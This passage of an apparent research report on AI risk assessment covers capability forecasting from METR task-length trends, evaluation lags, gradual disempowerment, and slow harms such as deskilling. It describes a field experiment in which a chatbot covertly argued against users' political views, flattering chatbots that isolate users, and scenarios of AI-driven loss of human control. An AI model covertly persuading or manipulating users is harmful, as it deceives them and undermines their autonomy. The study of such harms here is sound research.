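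One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypothesis tests, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which chance could easily explain. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a repeat of the 0.42 drop looks unlikely. A difference between countries remains possible, because half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American.

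This is good evidence against the simplest version of the displacement claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. More importantly, participants could rate both kinds of harm a 10, while a minister with money for one new team has to choose between them. The researchers also collected rankings and measures of support for policies in the first two experiments, but their published article tests displacement on the ratings.

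Hoes worded this claim carefully in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

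When a budget is fixed, more work on one risk means less on others. If an AI company has ten people to assess risks and moves four of them from fraud to loss of control, fraud gets less work, whatever those people believe about its importance. The dispute is about whether concern over catastrophe makes the budget bigger. If it persuades the company to hire ten more people, and three of them work on fraud, work on present harms loses only one person. If it persuades a government to create a new regulator, present harms might well get more work than before. Survey experiments can't show whether budgets grow in this way, however many people take part, but researchers could look for evidence in budgets, job descriptions and parliamentary timetables from before and after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when several governments began to take catastrophic risk seriously.

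## How far ahead AI capabilities can be forecast

Rating a risk over ten years requires a view of what AI will be able to do by then, and respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey each had to supply their own. Many forecasters start from METR's task-length horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. They broadly agree on how it has grown but not on how fast it will grow. Projections using two growth rates from 2026 estimates differ by a factor of about three after one year and more than 160 after five.

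### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

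Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded, and estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks. Then they had AI models attempt each task about eight times, and for each model they fitted a curve to the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success p is 50%, so h is the model's task-length horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

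The last step was to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate when it would reach tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029. The range began in mid-2028 and ended in mid-2030 or mid-2031, since the paper gives both dates. They noted that on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the date would more likely be 2027.

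The central estimate now looks too late. METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach month-long tasks by the summer of 2027. At METR's slower long-run rate, they would reach them by about the start of 2028.

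### How reliable the trend is

Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR (2026) later found that fitting reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks. The November update adds longer tasks.

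The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

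This pattern of errors is fortunate for a risk assessment. Getting today's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves every projected date by the same amount, about four to eight months. An error in the doubling time moves dates more the further ahead they are. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling-time estimate.

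Another problem is that METR's curve assumes each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

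The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era and barely changes the figures for the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that the relationship between task length and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those in the data, which stopped at about 30 hours. If difficulty again rises more slowly with length for tasks that take between a week and a year, models could cross that range in a release or two. If it rises faster, measured horizons could stall even while the models kept improving.

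Beyond a certain length, software projects may not get much harder for AI agents. Ajeya Cotra of METR observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a year-long software project is usually a collection of shorter tasks that a team can divide among its members. AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of any size, with some agents directing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

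The trend also covers a narrow kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work involves other people. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard, and METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in the November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. An assessor can learn a good deal about automated hacking from this trend, but would need other measurements for manipulation or bad medical advice.

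### From calendar time to capability

Over a given period, the task-length horizon grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the period divided by the doubling time. A reasonable slow estimate of the doubling time is 196.5 days, the long-run figure that METR (2026) calculated in January from an enlarged set of tasks. The fast estimate is the 3.6 months reported in November.

| Period | Slow: doublings | Slow: growth | Fast: doublings | Fast: growth | Fast growth divided by slow |
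|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 3.6 times | 3.3 | 10 times | 2.8 |
| 3 years | 5.6 | 48 times | 10 | 1,024 times | 21 |
| 5 years | 9.3 | 630 times | 16.7 | 104,000 times | 166 |

If task length starts at one 40-hour week, after one year it reaches about four weeks at the slow rate and ten at the fast rate. After three years, it reaches about one working year at the slow rate and about twenty at the fast rate. After five years, the fast rate gives about 2,000 working years, which doesn't correspond to any task a person could do. By then the calculation is useful only for showing how far apart the two assumptions are.

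The two forecasts differ by a factor of two after eight months and a factor of ten after 27 months. An assessor who can tolerate a tenfold disagreement about capability could therefore use a single assumption for a little over two years, while one who needs to be within a factor of two would have to replace it after eight months.

Which growth rate an assessment uses can determine whether it includes a particular harm. Suppose a harm becomes possible once AI can do software projects that take a person a working year. If AI can now do projects that take a person 40 hours, it would reach that point in 20 months at the fast rate and 36 months at the slow one, so a two-year assessment would include the harm only at the fast rate. Neither rate allows for a change in the trend, though Kwa and colleagues expected that automating AI research would probably speed it up and that limits on computing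 power could slow it down.

### How past forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments that had made very fast progress in 2025 seem plausible, perhaps with eight-hour task horizons by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%.

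The early forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress. On January 14, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and by March 5 Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The work-week horizon reported in November is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess. Cotra may therefore have overcorrected, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

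The AI Futures Project's own forecast dates have moved too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now put the current doubling time for task length at 4 months instead of 5.5. By August the group saw task length as a weak basis for this date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows what task length would correspond to such an AI, or whether any finite length would.

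A larger revision followed in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given that pace a probability below 4%.

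The whole group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, by which it means AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. In August, its most bullish member gave even odds of that happening before 2029. This is a big change to make on evidence outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

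Longer forecasts have hardly any track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, found too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated forecasters are. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. Changing the definition to the full automation of labour moved the median to 2116, 69 years later. According to the RAND review, even rewording the same definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

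Recent individual forecasts are also far apart. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. But he also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A forecaster with a distant median can therefore still think drastic change is quite possible within about two years.

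Forecasting is harder for outsiders because they cannot see what goes into a new model. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power one of the more predictive inputs, because they follow from the economics of hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capability. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A forecast based on those estimates would usually have overstated computing power and missed the larger effect of better algorithms.

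### From a capability to a harm

Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would not be enough to predict when a harm will occur, because someone has to get access to the model and use it, and other people may build defences in the meantime.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A hospital, for example, cannot benefit from a capable model until a company has built it into a product, regulators are satisfied and the staff have changed how they work. Factories were similarly slow to adopt electric motors because the large gains came only after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

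Some data from inside AI companies support this view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The benchmark estimate for September 2026 was a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes).

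The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was converted from another capability index rather than measured directly. A model's horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so the same model would have a much shorter horizon if it were measured by the times of experienced staff. Even a factor of 18 would not fully explain the 133-fold gap.

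The best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched in 2025, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues had reported that its annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion. Claude also writes most of Anthropic's production code. This adoption has been far faster than electrification. But programming may be the easiest case, since developers can choose their own tools and test the results immediately, and AI companies are unusually eager to use AI.

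The time that adoption adds therefore depends on the harm. If courts or hospitals must first come to depend on AI, adoption could add many years, and the uncertainty about how many could easily exceed the 16 months between the slow and fast dates for year-long tasks. Automated AI research needs almost no adoption time, because the company that builds the model also uses it. A cyber attack needs only one capable group with access. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so the harm also depends on whether they get access first and how quickly they install the repairs.

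### Delays in noticing a capability

Assessors may also find out late that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models how a limited testing budget can cause such delays.

Bova's model uses METR's estimate that AI time horizons double every seven months, and simulates a new system every three months from 2025 to 2030. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation includes tasks that the system has between a 90% and a 10% chance of solving. If the budget can't cover them all, the evaluators drop the hardest first. Bova then measures how soon they notice that a system has reached a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about twelve days.

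The delay depends on how the evaluators score the results. If they add up the tasks solved and give harder ones more weight, dropping the hardest tasks also removes the points a dangerous system would have earned. They then record the system crossing the threshold later than it actually does, or never record it during the simulation. If they fit METR's success curve instead, they detect the crossing on time even with a much smaller budget, because they can use results on easier tasks to estimate where the success rate falls to 50%.

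That second result is partly built into the simulation, because Bova's systems succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the evaluators fit, with a fixed slope. Nguyen and Fithian showed that real difficulty rises less evenly. A curve fitted to short tasks could badly mispredict performance on longer ones if the pattern of difficulty changed just beyond the short tasks.

Assuming that the cost of running a task doubles whenever its length does, a full evaluation becomes 3.6 times as expensive each year at the slow rate and ten times as expensive at the fast rate, before any fall in computing prices. The model leaves out the time needed for checking. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a new system, and its review of Anthropic's automated-research rating lagged by 113 days, about one doubling at the fast rate.

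### Why a two-year forecasting limit does not justify a two-year assessment

One argument for limiting risk assessments to two years is that nobody can forecast AI capabilities further ahead. The UK's old two-year horizon was defended on similar grounds.

Over two years, task length grows 13-fold at the slow rate and about 100-fold at the fast rate, so two years is not a natural boundary. The AI Futures Project changed its expectations substantially in less than three months. If assessments could cover only the period in which capability forecasts are reliable, most would have to stop after a few months.

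The bigger mistake is to leave out a harm because its date is unknown. Suppose a dangerous capability is certain to arrive within ten years, but the assessor has no idea when and treats every date as equally likely. Once the capability exists, it carries a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. The risk is then 0.4% over two years and 9.4% over ten. Both figures already account for the uncertainty about the date, and an assessment that stopped at two years would miss nearly all of the ten-year risk.

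A two-year limit would also exclude slow harms from today's chatbots, which an assessor could study without predicting a single new model.

The forecasting record does justify being less precise about later years. An assessor might give a probability for the next year or two, and beyond that describe what would happen if AI reached a named capability, whenever that was. This approach also suits step hazard, which comes with gains in capability. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, with observable events that would require a reassessment. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The task length reported in November 2026 was one work week, so reaching two weeks would take one doubling, or between three and a half and six and a half months.

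## Evidence on AI harms that build up slowly

Slow harm from today's AI may take years to appear, but most experiments on AI use last only weeks. Theorists have described how small effects could add up to a catastrophe. The effects researchers have measured so far are small or disputed, and some fade.

### From small effects to a loss that is hard to reverse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with what she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse. The process starts with a disturbance, which spreads through connected systems, grows through feedback, and finally pushes the whole system past a threshold.

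Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, when fake media have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. An AI-driven cyber attack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organize a joint response. One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that those civilizations were far less connected than the modern world.

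Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence gradually, without a final shock. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but much of people's influence comes from being needed as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do those jobs better, that influence shrinks even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

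One chain of effects in their account links hiring to political power. A company gives some of its work to AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI even more attractive. As wages shrink relative to the economy, governments collect less tax from workers and more from the profits of AI. Governments then have less to lose by neglecting their citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore people whose taxes they don't need.

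Up to this point, voters could still respond, for example by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this remedy could backfire, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Workers can't gain much by striking if nobody needs their labor, and a government with automated police has no officers who might refuse an order. By then, people would have lost the influence they needed to reverse the change. The economy might grow quickly throughout, so the usual statistics would show prosperity.

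This chain rests on argument rather than measurement. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people.

Neither account gives a timetable. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk has no units on its time axis, and she leaves setting critical thresholds to later work. Kulveit and colleagues quote one of the few dated estimates, from the researcher Andrew Critch. He sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. A ten-year assessment ending in 2036 could therefore miss all of the deaths, even if it covered much of the loss of control.

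### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that both accounts treat people as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas in practice threatened groups organize. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over issues including AI in 2023. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global, since the United States, China and the European Union already govern AI quite differently.

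The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. Such a break could come before the technology does and redirect or stop its development.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Kasirzadeh's curve zigzags to show temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and stronger democratic institutions. They also anticipated the main objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and that automated security forces could stop protests before they mattered. The historical examples are also inconclusive, because the looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

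The critique is more convincing as an argument against inevitability. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Several years of steady drift therefore give an assessor poor evidence about whether the drift will continue over the following ten.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested one slow harm directly. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get comfortable with it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups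 also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the covert campaign's effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation's was 0.36 (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread).

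The covert effect was small partly because few conversations gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the service, and by the end 60% had seen a mention. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

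Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point change immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how much of it would have lasted until an election.

An eight-week study is too short to show whether the effects of covert persuasion build up over years. Weekly surveys found no sign of growth, but they could easily have missed a steady increase, because the standard error of each weekly estimate was about half the size of the final effect and much of the exposure came in the last three weeks.

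There is better evidence that persuasion fades. In a side experiment during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a more positive view of it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, or 60% of its original size. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which conversations with AI left people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

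A simple calculation shows why the rate of fading matters so much. Suppose each week of covert persuasion adds the same small amount, and the total after eight weeks is 0.034 standard deviations. The first two rows below assume that 60% of a week's effect remains after three weeks, as in the side experiment, but differ in what happens after that.

| What happens to each week's effect | 8 weeks | 1 year | 5 years |
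|---|---|---|---|
| All of it eventually fades | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| A tenth is permanent and the rest fades | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.22 |
| None of it fades | 0.034 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

If the whole effect fades, the total levels off within a few months, because each week's addition only replaces what earlier weeks have lost. If a tenth of it is permanent, five years of persuasion move opinion more than six times as far as eight weeks. The side experiment counts against the last row, but a three-week follow-up is too short to distinguish between the first two. The calculation also takes its rate of fading from a different topic and a more direct kind of conversation, so it is an illustration rather than a prediction.

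The study also found a limiting effect of the kind Jedlička describes. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, though their actual use did not fall measurably during the eight weeks. A company could make a model more persuasive through training than these researchers did with instructions alone, but that would also be easier to detect.

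### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how getting used to this help affects doctors' own ability to detect adenomas.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall was real, the doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

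Budzyń and colleagues did not assign AI at random, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as saying only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

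Three months of data can't show where such a decline would end. It could not continue at the same pace, because detection would reach zero in less than a year. The data were also more than three years old at publication, having ended in March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

A longer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

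| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But their result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of roughly 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

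The trial's length of more than three and a half years is also a little misleading, because each doctor passed through the phases faster than that. For experienced doctors, the average colonoscopy in the phase after AI came only about four months later than the average one in the phase with it. The results are therefore weak evidence about a doctor who uses AI every day for ten years.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors improve with practice, so three years of ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill. A study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), even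 found that training with AI improved their later work.

This evidence doesn't support a forecast of steady decline. Over a long time horizon, a bigger worry is doctors who have always had AI. An experienced doctor who gets out of practice may regain lost skills, but one who never learned to work without AI would have no earlier skills to regain.

### What social media can and can't teach

Social media is the obvious example of a technology that spread widely before anyone understood its long-term effects. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026) uses it to identify what researchers should look for in AI.

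The studies it cites give a rough idea of how slowly the evidence accumulated. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. By 2007, a researcher had described how people's views shape the media they choose, which then shape their views. In 2013, others explained why the same content might affect people differently. An experiment published in 2018 showed that exposure to opposing views could increase political polarization. In 2021, a study found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online went on to express more of it.

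In the studies listed here, more than ten years passed between a clear theory and an experiment on a large social outcome. The list includes only studies that one paper cited, and experiments on narrower questions came earlier. Some basic questions stayed open even longer. A 2020 study found that social media use was associated with better well-being in some teenagers, worse well-being in others, and little or no difference in the rest, but it did not show that social media use caused these differences.

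Experiments on chatbots have come sooner, but they are still short. Velez and colleagues published their field experiment four years after the release of ChatGPT. The October paper also describes a three-week study in which flattering AI affected whom people turned to for advice and how satisfying they found their contact with other people. A four-week study found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use it assigned to people. Those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

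The comparison with social media is imperfect. A feed mostly selects posts that other people have written, while a chatbot can write a new reply to the user's latest objection. It can also remember fears the user revealed when asking about work and draw on them when answering questions about a marriage. Chats are usually visible only to the user and the company, whereas many people can see a public post. These differences could make chatbots more influential than feeds, although the October paper presents this as a hypothesis.

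Other differences suggest that a chatbot's influence could be more limited or easier to detect than a feed's. A feed can show political posts to someone who never asked for them, but the covert chatbot had to wait until the conversation offered a chance to bring up its message, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Outsiders can also send a chatbot the same question every week and see whether the answer changes. This would reveal a simple hidden instruction, but not influence that depends on one user's history.

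### Why event-based ratings miss slow harm

A likelihood score requires an event that either happens or doesn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For the gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose autonomy. But displacing labour could take decades, and no single layoff would count as the event. An assessor could put the event's likelihood at nearly 0% or nearly 100% depending on how much displacement qualifies. For a similar reason, the UK government avoids likelihood scores for chronic risks such as AI.

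Some slow processes end in an event, but the event comes too late to be a useful starting point for an assessment. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. Automated trading had taken years to spread through the market. An assessment that began at the crash would have covered half an hour of harm and left out the years in which regulators could have acted.

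It is also hard to tell whether AI caused a slow harm. A man might keep asking a chatbot whether his quarrels prove that other people can't be trusted, always get a sympathetic reply, and have fewer friends after a year. The chatbot may have isolated him, or he may have turned to it because he was already lonely. The October paper, which gives a similar example, argues that this uncertainty calls for a better study and is no reason to rank the harm lower.

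### What to measure early

Three kinds of measurement would make slow harm easier to see. A baseline records how things stood before AI arrived. A stock is the amount that has built up so far, such as the number of people a covert message has reached. The rate of change is how fast the stock is growing. The table applies these measurements to the harms in this section, using some of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose.

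| Possible harm | Baseline | Stock | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | A chatbot's answers to fixed questions before an update | Share of users who have received the message | Newly reached users per week |
| Loss of medical skill | Detection rate before AI | Current detection rate in procedures without AI | Change per quarter |
| Loss of economic influence | Labour's share of national income, about 60% in the US | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Change per year, and whether it is speeding up |

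The persuasion study shows why it is worth tracking how many people a message has reached separately from how persuasive it is. Before the researchers changed their service, the covert message was reaching about 32 new people a week. At that pace, it would have needed 11 more weeks to reach as many as it eventually did. An assessor who knew only the chatbot's persuasiveness in a test would have badly overestimated its influence.

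The choice of comparison also affects how soon a warning comes. Suppose labour's share of income starts at 60% and falls by half a percentage point in the first year, and that each year's fall is a quarter larger than the last. An alarm set for a single-year fall of more than 3 points would sound in year ten, when the share was down to about 43%. An alarm set for a total fall of 5 points from the baseline would sound in year six, at about 54%. Checking whether the falls were getting larger might reveal the trend by year four. Real figures fluctuate, so the earlier alarms would also be wrong more often.

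None of these measurements shows how close a society is to a point of no return, because nobody knows where such points are. Kasirzadeh suggests that organizations monitoring different sectors share their findings, as financial regulators do, since trouble in one sector can weaken another. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking links between sectors, such as the use of AI in lobbying, which can turn economic power into political power.

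For individual users, the October paper suggests watching for chatbots that keep agreeing without good reason, give an increasingly narrow range of advice, or repeatedly return to a weakness they have inferred. Detecting this could require a company to keep and search people's most private conversations, so the paper recommends obtaining consent, limiting storage and collecting no more data than necessary.

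Baselines are the most urgent because nobody can collect them retroactively. Budzyń and colleagues could compare detection rates only because the Polish centres had records from before AI and continued to do some procedures without it. A hospital that used AI for every patient could no longer check what its doctors could do alone. It could do a random sample of procedures without AI, but some patients in that sample would probably leave with a growth that the AI would have caught. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients when they used AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it.

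## Fixed horizons in climate policy, engineering and nuclear waste

Greenhouse gases also do their harm slowly, and in the 1990s climate negotiators had to decide how many years of that harm to count. They chose 100, which scientists had offered only as a starting point for discussion. Other fields use different time horizons, from the 50-year life of an ordinary building to the 10,000 years for which the United States once planned to limit radiation from buried nuclear waste.

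### How 100 years became the standard for greenhouse gases

A kilogram of methane traps far more heat than a kilogram of carbon dioxide, but most of it breaks down within twenty years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A government that wants to add the two gases together needs an exchange rate. The usual one is the global warming potential (GWP), which divides the heat trapped by a kilogram of a gas over a set period by the heat trapped by a kilogram of carbon dioxide over the same period:

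$$\text{GWP}(\eta) = \frac{\int_0^{\eta} F_{\text{gas}}(t)\,dt}{\int_0^{\eta} F_{\text{CO}_2}(t)\,dt}$$

F(t) is the extra heat a kilogram traps t years after its release. In the notation of Logan and colleagues, the release is the event and η is the consequence window. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its latest values for methane from fossil fuels in 2021. They appear below with its first estimates for methane, from 1990.

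| Consequence window | Methane, 1990 estimate | Fossil methane, 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 63 | 82.5 |
| 100 years | 21 | 29.8 |
| 500 years | 9 | 10.0 |

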